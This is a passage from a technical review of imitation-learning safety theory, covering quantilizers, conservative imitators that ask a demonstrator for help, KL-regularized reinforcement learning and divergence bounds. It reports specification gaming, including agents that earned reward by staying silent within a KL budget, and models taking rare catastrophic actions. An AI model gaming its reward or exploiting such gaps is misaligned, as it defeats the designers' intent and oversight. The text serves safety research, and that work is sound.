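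Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed when the guarantee fails. Carey splits what the designer wants into an explicit reward, which the system is given, and an implicit reward, which it never sees. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least −k when humans act, a quantilizer loses at most k/r to it. If the implicit reward can also be arbitrarily large, there is no guarantee, and exact imitation is the only safe policy in the worst case. Human behavior may look acceptable on average because great benefits offset great harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. This is another case of the dropping problem, because a cap on q/p doesn't preserve the good things humans do.

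Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the explicit reward was misleading. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. Carey built each quantilizer by behavior cloning on the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, the quantilizers performed the intended task better than reinforcement learning on the explicit reward. The quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations was substantially better at hopping than plain imitation, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks. Carey warns that the theoretical guarantee may not hold for the trained systems, because behavior cloning only approximates the intended distribution.

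MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The caps multiply, so a system that picks from the top 10% six times in a row can follow some sequences of actions a million times as often as a human would. Another problem is that the base distribution would probably be a trained model in practice. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that such a model is very unlikely to try to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, since both are rare in its base distribution. If the model imitates humans imperfectly, the cap applies to the model's probabilities instead of the human's. An imitator with a forward KL of 0.1 might, in 9.5% of cases, take an action that humans never take. If that action ranks highly, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% would take it 95% of the time.

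### An imitator that asks for help

It would be better to have an imitator that never overestimates what the human would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that comes close. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it does the following:

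1. It ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. They add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and with the leftover probability θ it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

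The imitator takes an action a with the lowest probability that any of the models it keeps assigns to a. If the true model is among them, this can't exceed the human's probability p(a). The imitator also asks the demonstrator to act with probability θ, which adds θ·p(a), so the total probability of a is at most (1 + θ)·p(a). This bounds the likelihood ratio at each step, and the bound tightens as the models' predictions converge.

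Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the sum of θ³ over an unlimited lifetime has a finite expected value, so requests for help become rarer over time. Over H steps, the reverse KL between the imitator's trajectories and the demonstrator's grows no faster than H<sup>2/3</sup>, so the average per step goes to zero. Unlike earlier theory, these results don't require the environment to restart after a mistake.

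In their illustration, an employee of a travel agency sends restaurant preferences for three demanding clients, and a client leaves if the choices stop looking like the employee's. The imitator considers about half a million models of the employee. It was run 20 times for 32,768 steps each, and roughly 12,300 steps per run needed a recommendation. It asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client left. In one case, the models it was keeping assigned probabilities between 11% and 44% to the same set of preferences, so it used the lowest, 11%.

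Their main result for rare events is that the chance of a bad event under the imitator goes to zero as its chance under the demonstrator does. The bound is

q(B) ≤ H²S / [log(H²S/(27p(B))) − 3 log log(1 + H<sup>2/3</sup>S<sup>1/3</sup>/(3p(B)<sup>1/3</sup>))]³,

where B is the bad event (counted on the imitator's side only while the true model stays in the set), S = |A|α<sup>−3</sup>(24/w + 12), and |A| is the number of actions. Only the logarithm of p(B) appears, as with reverse KL, and the constants are large. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if the human's probability of causing B is below about 10<sup>−7,400</sup>. It therefore covers things the human would never do, but for a one-in-a-million event it says nothing. The per-step bound would give a far better result if the imitator rarely asked for help. The proof can't assume this, because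 the limit on requests holds only on average, and a rare event could coincide with an unusually long run of them.

A larger difficulty is that all these results assume the demonstrator is realizable. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many settings, and suggest it is plausible that the imitator would avoid bad events that the best available model rarely causes. Whether this makes the imitator safe depends on how "best" is defined, as the driving example shows. Suppose the only candidate models are L, R and M, with equal prior weights, and the human crashes in 1% of trips. At first the three models disagree so much that the imitator asks for help 97% of the time. But Bayesian updating favors the model with the lowest forward KL, which is M. Each answer from the human raises M's weight relative to L's by 0.80 nats on average, so even with α as low as 10<sup>−14</sup>,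 M is the only model left after about 40 answers. The imitator then stops asking for help and crashes in 30% of trips.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a more practical method based on a similar idea. It combines k models, and the user assumes that at least s of them are safe but doesn't know which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and looks up the probability that each of the k models gives it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it gives no answer. For any set of bad outputs, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, which is a likelihood-ratio bound relative to those models.

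In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. With s = 2, the algorithm never returned such a picture, whereas picking a source at random would return one a third of the time. The algorithm declined to answer for 37% of prompts when R was 1 and for none when R was 4. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, in which case the algorithm would almost always decline. They add that the risk accumulates over repeated calls. The method also inherits any error that the safe models share, so it would not help if every available imitator had the same leftover error.

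### A KL limit relative to an imperfect imitator

Developers often train a language model to imitate people and then improve it by KL-regularized reinforcement learning, with the imitator as the reference model. They hope that the new model (the agent, below) will stay close to human behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this hope is misplaced if the imitator only approximates the human.

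Their first point is that a small KL from human to imitator and a small KL from agent to imitator don't guarantee a small KL from agent to human. Suppose the human never does X, the imitator does X 5% of the time, and the agent is identical to the imitator. The forward KL from human to imitator is 0.05 and the KL from agent to imitator is zero, yet the KL from agent to human is infinite. The agent can also do X much more often than the imitator does. If the imitator does X 9.5% of the time, an agent that does X every time has a KL to the imitator of only 2.4 nats.

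Their main theorem shows that an agent can find such openings even when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner. The imitator considers every computable model of the human, and each extra bit in a model's program halves its prior weight. For any event that has not yet happened, each model of the human has a second version that behaves identically until the event and then switches to pursuing the agent's reward. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second model starts with at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the first. Past data can't separate the two, because they have always made the same predictions. The imitator must therefore give a probability of at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> to the human behaving this way after the event, and the agent can do so with a total KL divergence from the imitator of no more than Δ log 2 nats. For a switch that takes 20 bits to describe, this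 limit is about 14 nats.

Δ is small if the reward and the event are both simple to describe. More demonstrations help only because simple events happen during them, leaving more complex ones still to come. The complexity of the simplest event still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The human may well be realizable here, so the problem comes from situations that no demonstration covers. Misspecification would add to it, since a misspecified imitator can overestimate an action's probability even in familiar situations.

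Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an openly available model, played the student. The agent's reward was a separate program's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the imitator to which the agent had to stay close, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens. The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which gave the agents half the maximum reward. The agents used most of their budget early on to establish the silence. Maintaining it added little KL, because Mixtral tends to continue a simple pattern. Agents with 10 nats did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral above the 20-nat agents in 89% of cases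 and above the 10-nat agents in 85%.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something that happens once in 22,000 conversations into something that happens every time. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent in this way. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than its KL from Mixtral suggested. They could not measure the human probability, so this is a judgment about the training data. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower KL per token, but the silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so the researchers advise developers to watch the total KL. The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple patterns, but it doesn't test whether an agent would wait for an unprecedented event. The researchers say their models were too weak to exhibit the full failure.

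They still prefer a KL limit to a total variation limit, even though total variation obeys the triangle inequality. They prove that if an agent maximizes its reward within a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely than before. With a limit of 0.1, the agent could move up to 10% of its probability to a catastrophic action that the human never takes, even if the imitator copied the human perfectly. A finite KL from agent to human rules this out.

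The remedy they propose is to measure the agent's KL from the conservative imitator of 2022. Because that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does (while the true model remains in its set), the agent's KL from the human is at most its KL from the imitator. The same reasoning works for any imitator that satisfies q ≤ t·p:

KL(agent‖human) ≤ KL(agent‖imitator) + log t.

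With t = 1.1, the extra term is 0.095 nats. A small KL between imitator and human, in either direction, gives no such inequality, because it averages the error over the human's actions or the imitator's, and the agent can concentrate on the few actions where the error is large. The agent would also need permission to decline to act, since the conservative imitator may give every available action a probability close to zero. No one had a workable approximation of that imitator for large models when the paper appeared. The paper suggests that an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there are strong grounds to believe that the ensemble covers every plausible account of the human.

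## Theorems on learning with forward and reverse KL

The inequalities in the previous section start from an imitator whose divergence from the human is already known. Learning theorists ask how small that divergence can get when an algorithm has n recorded trajectories and a limited policy class. Their results for unrealizable demonstrators usually take the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

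error of the learned policy ≤ C × (smallest error in the policy class) + data term,

where the data term shrinks to zero as n grows. The smallest error in the class is the misspecification itself, and no algorithm that picks a policy from the class can go below it. C is the approximation factor. If C is 10 and the best available policy has an error of 0.01, the learned policy may end up with an error of 0.1 however much data it has. To keep the formulas simple, the theorems below assume that the class contains a finite number N of policies, and their data terms contain log(N/δ)/n. The size of C depends on how one measures error, and one algorithm can have a small factor by one measure and an enormous factor by another.

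### The realizable baseline

If the class contains the demonstrator, the smallest error is zero and only the data term remains. Foster and colleagues proved that, in this case, behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss (log loss) gives a squared Hellinger distance of at most 2 log(N/δ)/n between the demonstrator's and the imitator's trajectory distributions. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0034, regardless of trajectory length.

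If the demonstrator is also deterministic, the imitator's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 8R log(2N/δ)/n, where R is the range of the total reward. In the same example, that is 1.4% of R. The corresponding bound for cloning with a loss that only counts wrong actions is larger by a factor of order H, so the choice of loss matters even when the imitator can match the demonstrator exactly.

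The proof avoids compounding errors by looking at whole trajectories. Suppose both policies choose an action in every state, but only one of them acts. The probability that they agree at every step is a sum over trajectories, and each term multiplies the environment's probabilities by both policies' probabilities for the actions taken. Swapping the policies doesn't change this sum, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whether the imitator or the demonstrator acts. A trajectory with a disagreement loses at most R. Foster and colleagues also cloned trained experts on a simulated walking robot, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 300. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon in either experiment.

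The horizon H can still enter through N and R. If policies have separate parameters for each step, the log N of their class grows in proportion to H, although language models and most other neural policies share parameters across steps. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H.

People are rarely deterministic, and a random demonstrator is harder to match. The main term in the shortfall becomes proportional to √(σ² log(N/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the expected reward. A driver's random choice between passing on the left or right adds nothing to σ² if both sides are equally good. In the worst case, with rewards of up to 1 per step, learning a useful policy takes on the order of H² recordings. This holds even if there are only two candidate policies and the learner can question the demonstrator during training.

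### Log loss judged by Hellinger distance

Rohatgi and colleagues studied log-loss cloning when the class does not contain the demonstrator. They assume that p(a|s)/q(a|s) is at most W for every action, state and candidate policy. The approximation factor in squared Hellinger distance is then of order H log W. (The plain algorithm's factor also grows as 1/δ, but they remove this dependence by training on several separate parts of the data and comparing the results.) They also construct a problem in which the factor is as large as order H log W, even with unlimited data.

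Here is their construction with particular numbers. A demonstrator answers each prompt with 100 tokens, each either *a* or *b*. Every token is *a* for ordinary prompts and prompts of type X, and *b* for prompts of type Y. The policy class contains only two imitators, A and B.

| | Share of prompts | Imitator A | Imitator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 30.8% | Exact | Exact |
| Type X | 69.1% | Exact | First token wrong in 20% of responses |
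| Type Y | 0.1% | Each token right with probability 1/1,000 | Exact |
| Wrong responses overall | | 0.1% | 13.8% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | | 0.002 | 0.146 |
| Forward KL | | 0.69 | 0.15 |

A's forward KL is 100 × log 1,000 = 691 nats on a type Y prompt, whereas B's is log(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats on a type X prompt. Log-loss cloning therefore selects B, even though B's squared Hellinger distance is 73 times as large as A's. If responses had 1,000 tokens and type Y prompts were ten times rarer, both forward KLs would stay the same. B would be wrong 13.8% of the time, as before, but A would be wrong 0.01% of the time, and B's squared Hellinger distance would be about 730 times as large as A's.

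B may be the better choice, because A gets every type Y prompt wrong. If those prompts are emergencies, one such failure might matter more than 138 small slips on type X. Forward KL protects minority behavior here, but the size of the penalty depends on how many tokens the response has and how small A's probabilities are, not on the harm done.

Without a limit on W, no finite factor covers every case. Rohatgi and colleagues choose W so that nearly all prompts other than type Y are type X. With 100 tokens and 0.1% of prompts being type Y, a W of about 22,000 is enough. Cloning still selects B, which is now wrong in 20% of all responses. As type Y prompts become rarer and A's probabilities on them smaller, A's overall error goes to zero while B's stays at 20%.

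If the demonstrator's own probabilities are available, training with log[(1 − λ)q + λp] instead of log q, for a very small λ, can remove the dependence on W, because the ratio of p to this mixture cannot exceed 1/λ. The factor is then of order H log(Hn) and again depends on δ.

Removing the factor of H is harder. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits the policy one step at a time has a factor of at least order H in the worst case, even if it knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities up to the current step. In the problem they use to prove this, the best policy in the class has an error of 2<sup>−H</sup>, or about 10<sup>−30</sup> for 100 steps. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether all such methods do this badly at realistic levels of misspecification, though the example above shows that log loss does.

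### A bounded score

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that recorded actions contain enough information for a constant factor. They use the ρ-estimator, a method that the statisticians Yannick Baraud, Lucien Birgé and Mathieu Sart developed for fitting distributions with a misspecified model. It compares candidate policies in pairs. For a recorded trajectory, let x be the probability that policy q gives to all its actions together, divided by the probability that a rival q′ gives to them. The score of q against q′ is

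τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1)/(√(1/x) + 1),

which is 0 if the two are equal, close to 1 if q makes the trajectory far less likely than q′ does, and close to −1 in the opposite case. The algorithm adds up the scores over all recordings and picks the policy whose worst total against any rival is lowest.

In the example, a type Y prompt adds almost exactly 1 to A's score against B, whereas log loss would penalize A by 691 nats. A type X prompt adds −0.056. Averaged over prompts, A's score against B is 0.001 − 0.039 = −0.038 and B's score against A is +0.038, so the ρ-estimator selects A.

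The squared Hellinger distance of the selected policy is at most 68 times the smallest in the class, plus a data term of order log(N/δ)/n. Neither term contains H or W. Because the squared distance cannot exceed 2, the bound is informative only if the best policy's squared distance is below about 0.03. Even a much smaller factor might not help for long texts, because a model of limited capacity could be close to the maximum distance from human writing over thousands of tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for language model pretraining.

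Computation is a greater obstacle. Log loss is a sum over steps, so gradient descent can reduce it a few tokens at a time. The ρ-estimator scores a policy against a rival using the ratio of their probabilities for a whole trajectory, then picks the policy whose maximum score against any rival is smallest. Comparing every pair of N policies on n trajectories of H steps takes time proportional to N²nH, which is easy for ten trained models but impossible for every setting of a neural network's weights.

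A better algorithm probably cannot avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues consider models that apply a softmax to fixed features, for which log-loss training is efficient. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for these models achieves a constant factor, or even one that grows as slowly as exp((log H)<sup>0.99</sup>). A factor of about √H remains possible. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they give an algorithm that learns K tokens at a time and achieves a factor of order H/K, but its running time and data requirements rise steeply with K. The hardness result does not apply to a learner that also sees the demonstrator's probabilities, so it is more relevant to imitating people than to distilling models.

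Even a factor of 1 would not make the imitator in the driving example safe, because M has the smallest Hellinger distance from the human.

### Forward KL as the measure of error

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about log-loss cloning. They measure error by the forward KL between whole trajectories and assume that log(p/q) is at most G at every step for every candidate, which is the assumption of Rohatgi and colleagues with G = log W. For any ε > 0 and a policy that shares its parameters across steps, they prove that, up to numerical constants,

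KL(P‖Q̂) ≤ (1 + ε) × (smallest forward KL in the class) + [(1 + ε)²/ε] × (HG + 1) log(N/δ)/n,

where Q̂ is the learned policy's trajectory distribution. The approximation factor no longer contains H, which appears in the data term instead. Choosing a smaller ε brings the factor closer to 1 but makes the data term larger. A factor of exactly 1 is impossible with a data term that shrinks as 1/n, because in some problems every learner has a constant chance of exceeding the smallest forward KL by an amount of order H/√n.

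The two theorems are compatible because they judge the same policy by different measures. In the example with A and B, cloning selects B, which has the lowest forward KL in the class, so its factor in forward KL is 1. In squared Hellinger distance, the same choice has a factor of 73. One can also derive the larger factor from the smaller one. If p/q is at most W at every step, the ratio for a whole trajectory is at most W<sup>H</sup>, and a standard inequality gives

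squared Hellinger distance ≤ forward KL ≤ (2 + H log W) × squared Hellinger distance.

An algorithm with a constant factor in forward KL therefore has a factor of at most order H log W in squared Hellinger distance, which agrees with the results of Rohatgi and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues call the factor of H an artifact of Hellinger distance and prefer forward KL, partly because more data can offset an H in the data term but not one in the approximation factor. This is a good reason if the goal is to predict human text well, but it is less convincing if the goal is to know how often a trajectory goes wrong. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the smallest forward KL in the class usually grows with H, because forward KL adds up over steps. A constant multiple of it therefore grows too. To convert the result into a statement about behavior, they use Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total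 variation distance by √(KL/2). At 2 nats this bound reaches 1, the largest possible total variation, so it gives no information. A constant factor in forward KL also allows the driving imitator to be M, which has the lowest forward KL of the three.

The H in the data term is unavoidable too. Xu and colleagues construct problems where the class contains the demonstrator, yet the expected forward KL of any selected policy is at least of order HG² log N/n, for G up to 1. The baseline result of Foster and colleagues has no H because it uses squared Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 2 however long the trajectory is.

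The assumption that log(p/q) is at most G requires every candidate imitator to give some probability to everything the demonstrator might do. A softmax always does this, though G can be large. With 100,000 tokens and scores between −10 and 10, the smallest probability a softmax can give is about e<sup>−31.5</sup>, so G could be as high as 31.5. An imitator that can only pass on the left violates the assumption if the human sometimes passes on the right.

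### Reverse KL and the opposite assumption

For reverse KL, the demonstrator has to cover the imitators. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, assume that every candidate's probability for any possible trajectory is at most e<sup>B</sup> times the demonstrator's. This is a likelihood-ratio bound with t = e<sup>B</sup>. Their main theorem also works under a weaker condition, which prevents rare trajectories with very large losses from dominating the average. If the demonstrator reveals its full action distribution in every visited state, their algorithm returns a policy with

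KL(Q̂‖P) ≤ constant × B × [(smallest reverse KL in the class) + log(N/δ)/n].

They prove that the data term must be at least of order B log(N/δ)/n, and that any learner with a data term of this order has an approximation factor of at least order B in the worst case. H does not appear in the formula, but B can grow with H. If q/p is at most e<sup>G</sup> at each step, B can be as large as HG.

Liu and colleagues consider their assumption the more natural of the two for distillation, since a small student may do only some of what its teacher does. An imitator that always passes on the left satisfies it easily. But the assumption also excludes imitators that do things the demonstrator never does, which is the failure that matters most for safety. If the human driver never crashed, L, R and M would all violate this assumption but still satisfy that of Xu and colleagues.

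Even when the assumption holds, the factor of B weakens the guarantee considerably. In the original driving example, the human crashes in 1% of trips and M in 30%, so B is at least log 30 = 3.4. L has the smallest reverse KL, 0.44 nats. Even if the constant in the theorem were 1, the learned policy could have a reverse KL of up to 1.5 nats with unlimited data. M's reverse KL is 0.79 nats, so the theorem does not rule out learning M, although exactly minimizing reverse KL would.

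### When on-policy training keeps the worse policy

At each round, on-policy training picks the policy that best fits the demonstrator's probabilities in the states that the current imitator reached. Liu and colleagues prove that this can fail badly, with an example that has two steps and two candidate policies. In driving terms, half of all trips start on road 1 and half on road 2. Road 1 has an exit to a side street. The human takes the exit in 0.67% of the trips that start there, and practically never makes a U-turn on the side street. The two candidates are:

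- Stay, which takes the exit exactly as rarely as the human, but would almost always make a U-turn on the side street. On road 2 it differs very slightly from the human.
- Leave, which takes the exit more than 99.99% of the time and then drives just as the human would. On road 2 it copies the human exactly.

| | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, each policy on its own trips | 0.07 | 2.50 |
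| Average loss of both policies on Leave's trips | 10.0 | 2.50 |
| The same trips after the correction described below | 0.007 | 0.50 |

Stay is much closer to the human, because it almost never reaches the side street. But if training starts with Leave, nearly every trip on road 1 ends up on that street, where Stay would lose 20 nats. Leave loses only 5 nats on the same trip, all for taking the exit, so the algorithm keeps Leave and collects more trips of the same kind. Leave stays on road 1 so rarely that 1,000 trips have only about a 2% chance of including one where it does. If a coin toss chooses the starting policy, training therefore ends with the worse policy almost half the time.

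Changing the divergence does not help, because the proof covers forward KL, reverse KL, mixtures of the two and clipped versions, as long as training compares candidates on trips that earlier policies generated. Ke and colleagues give a closely related warning about an imitator that leaves the track immediately. The proof assumes that training picks the best of a fixed list of policies at each round, whereas a neural network changes in small steps and could learn to take the exit less often. The example therefore shows that these objectives can rank policies wrongly, but not how often this happens in practice.

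Liu and colleagues repair the comparison in two ways. They weight the loss in each state by the candidate's probability of reaching it divided by the current policy's probability of reaching it, and cap this weight at 1. The transition probabilities cancel, so the learner can compute the weight without a model of the environment. They also cap each policy's total loss on a trip at 1. On Leave's trips, Stay's loss on the side street falls from 20 to 1 and gets a weight of 0.0067, since Stay would rarely be there. Stay now scores far better than Leave.

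The full algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate, picks one at random in proportion to these weights for each trip, and lowers the weights of candidates that compare badly. The factor of B comes from the cap on losses, because a policy with a small capped loss may have a true loss about B times as large. Keeping a separate weight for every possible setting of a neural network is infeasible, and Liu and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

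### Full distributions and single probabilities

The same guarantee holds without running the imitator. Given the demonstrator's trajectories and its full action distribution at each step, Liu and colleagues add up a candidate's reverse KL over the states in each trajectory, cap the sum at 1, and choose the candidate with the lowest average. They prove that, with the cap, averaging over the demonstrator's states gives the same result as averaging over the candidate's own states, up to a constant. Without it, a candidate could score badly because of states that the demonstrator visits but the candidate never would, and the factor would rise to roughly B².

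The source of the trajectories matters more if the demonstrator reveals only the probability of the action taken. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions and the demonstrator strongly prefers one of them. If the imitator picks actions and asks for their probabilities, each wrong guess rules out only that action, so it needs about 500 guesses on average to find the preferred one. One action chosen by the demonstrator would probably reveal it. Liu and colleagues turn this example into a lower bound, which shows that learning from the imitator's own trajectories with such limited feedback can require more data by a factor of up to roughly the number of actions (less if there are few candidate policies or B is small). Learning from the demonstrator's trajectories does not require this extra data if the likelihood-ratio bound holds.

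### Human demonstrators

Recordings of human actions are enough to rank imitators by forward KL, but not by reverse KL, which requires the human's probabilities. Even for forward KL, the recordings don't show how much error remains, because the human's entropy is unknown.

Suppose an imitator takes some action in 1% of cases, and the action never appears in 10,000 independent recordings of human choices.

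| Human's true rate | Chance of no example in 10,000 | Action's term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.05 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 0.16 nats |
| Never | 100% | Infinite |

We cannot distinguish the last two rows using the recordings, so no calculation based on the recordings alone can put a finite upper limit on the reverse KL. We can conclude with 95% confidence that the human's rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but limiting the reverse KL requires a lower bound on that rate. A discriminator has the same problem. If its training data contain the action 100 times from the imitator and never from the human, its estimate of q/p depends on how it extrapolates, and a slightly different network or penalty could change that estimate greatly.

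The two coverage assumptions also differ in whether an engineer can make them true. Mixing a little uniform randomness into each policy ensures that every imitator covers the human. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and one random token in a million, p/q cannot exceed 10<sup>11</sup> whatever the human does, so G is at most 25.3. About one in 1,000 responses would then contain a random token, if each response is 1,000 tokens long. Engineers have no comparable way to ensure that the human covers every imitator, because they would need to know which actions the human would sometimes take. An imitator that hands uncertain decisions to the human, like the one designed by Cohen and colleagues, comes close, but its guarantee assumes a realizable demonstrator.

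These limits determine which theorems still apply when the demonstrator is a person:

| Method | Error measure | Coverage assumption | Approximation factor | Works with recorded human actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning (Foster and colleagues) | Hellinger | None, but the class must contain the human | Not needed | Yes |
| Log-loss cloning (Rohatgi and colleagues) | Hellinger | Imitators cover the human | Order H log W | Yes |
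| Log loss mixed with the demonstrator's probabilities (Rohatgi and colleagues) | Hellinger | None | Order H log(Hn) | No |
| ρ-estimator (Rohatgi and colleagues) | Hellinger | None | At most 68 | Yes, for short lists of policies |
| Log-loss cloning (Xu and colleagues) | Forward KL | Imitators cover the human | 1 + ε | Yes |
| Capped reverse KL (Liu and colleagues) | Reverse KL | Human covers the imitators | Order B | No |
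| ρ-estimator, converted to reverse KL | Reverse KL | Human covers the imitators | Order B | Only if one accepts an assumption that data cannot confirm |

The last row combines two papers. For learning from demonstrator trajectories with limited feedback, Liu and colleagues use a Hellinger method from Rohatgi and colleagues that requires the demonstrator's probabilities. The ρ-estimator satisfies the same Hellinger bound using actions alone, so it can replace that method. Under the likelihood-ratio bound, reverse KL is at most a constant times B times the squared Hellinger distance, which gives the factor of order B.

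Zhang and colleagues show that recordings alone can lack necessary information when the imitator cannot match the demonstrator exactly. People can also label states that the imitator reaches, as in DAgger, but each label is still a single action, and Liu and colleagues analyze two other kinds of feedback.

If the human does not cover the imitators, the reverse-KL guarantee fails, but the Hellinger guarantee behind it still holds. The Hellinger guarantee also limits how often the imitator takes actions that the human never takes, because the imitator's total probability for them cannot exceed its squared Hellinger distance from the human. If the best policy on a short list has a squared distance of 0.001, then with enough recordings the policy the ρ-estimator selects takes such actions in at most about 6.8% of trajectories.

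## Theorems on moment matching

Guarantees for reverse KL require the human's action probabilities, or an assumption about them that we cannot check from recordings. Moment matching requires neither, because it compares the averages of test functions under the human and the imitator, and we can estimate both averages from samples. Its guarantees depend on the choice of test functions.

The theory treats training as a game between the imitator and an adversary. The adversary picks the function in F whose average differs most between the imitator and the demonstrator. The imitator changes its policy to reduce that difference, and the adversary picks again. At equilibrium, the imitator has the policy q that minimizes

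the maximum over f in F of (E<sub>q</sub>[f] − E<sub>p</sub>[f]).

F usually contains −f whenever it contains f, so doing too little of something counts as much as doing too much.

### From feature averages to a game

The idea goes back to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). The designer lists features of a state, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The human's reward is unknown, but Abbeel and Ng assume it is a weighted sum of these features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations are the expected totals of the features over a trajectory, with later steps counting less. If the imitator's feature expectations are within a Euclidean distance ε of the human's, its expected reward is within ε of the human's, whatever the true weights are.

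Their algorithm alternates between two steps. The first finds the weights under which the human beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and the second uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the first step as training a classifier to tell the human from the learner, and the second as searching for a policy that the classifier labels as human. The algorithm stops when the margin falls below ε. Its output can be a mixture, which picks one of the policies at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end.

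Abbeel and Ng tested this in a driving simulator, using two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. One demonstrator hit as many cars as possible and was in a collision about 12% of the time, compared with 13% for the imitator. A careful demonstrator had no collisions, and the imitator was in one about 0.01% of the time. The features included collisions, so the algorithm reproduced the collision rate whether high or low.

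Many mixtures can have the same feature averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that matches the averages and has the highest entropy. In a deterministic environment, each path's probability is then proportional to exp(θ·f), where f is the list of the path's feature totals and θ is the learned weights. These distributions form an exponential family, so the member that matches the averages also has the lowest forward KL in the family.

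Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a two-player zero-sum game and changed its goal. They point out that an imitator that matches the human's feature averages performs almost the same as the human, even when the human performs badly. If the designer knows which features are good, the imitator can instead maximize its worst-case advantage over the human. It may then beat the human on every listed feature, but Syed and Schapire acknowledge that such a policy partly ignores the human. This helps performance but is a drawback if the aim is to stay close to human conduct, so the relevant version here is the two-sided one, in which the imitator tries to match the human's averages rather than exceed them.

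### Three kinds of test function

Swamy and colleagues extended the game to general test functions and asked how the loss grows with the horizon. The loss is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the imitator's, with a reward between −1 and 1 at each of H steps. One can compute it directly by comparing rewards along each policy's own trajectories. Two other formulas use Q-values. Let v<sub>q</sub>(s, a) be the total reward expected from now on after taking action a in state s and then following q, and define v<sub>p</sub> in the same way for the demonstrator. Then

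loss = the sum over t of E<sub>s<sub>t</sub>∼P</sub> [E<sub>a∼p</sub> v<sub>q</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a) − E<sub>a∼q</sub> v<sub>q</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a)]

loss = the sum over t of E<sub>s<sub>t</sub>∼Q</sub> [E<sub>a∼p</sub> v<sub>p</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a) − E<sub>a∼q</sub> v<sub>p</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a)]

The first formula compares the two policies' actions in the demonstrator's states and assumes the imitator acts from then on. The second compares their actions in the imitator's states and assumes the demonstrator takes over afterward. The true Q-values are unknown, so the adversary looks for the worst case among all the Q-values that the possible rewards can produce.

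In the table, ε is the imitator's average gap per step as a fraction of the largest possible gap, and u is the recoverability constant defined below. Each lower bound comes from problems in which an imitator with a gap of ε loses at least that much, up to a constant.

| Test functions | What the game compares | Required access | Loss at most | Lower bound | Upper bound for H = 100, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
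| On-policy reward | Rewards along each policy's own trajectories | Recordings and rollouts | 2εH | εH | 0.2 |
| Off-policy Q-value | Actions in the demonstrator's states | Recordings only | 2εH² | εH² | 20 |
| On-policy Q-value | Actions in the imitator's states | Rollouts and a demonstrator who answers queries | εuH | εH | 0.1u |

These bounds hold for any algorithm that solves the corresponding game. Swamy and colleagues place behavior cloning in the off-policy family and DAgger in the on-policy Q-value family.

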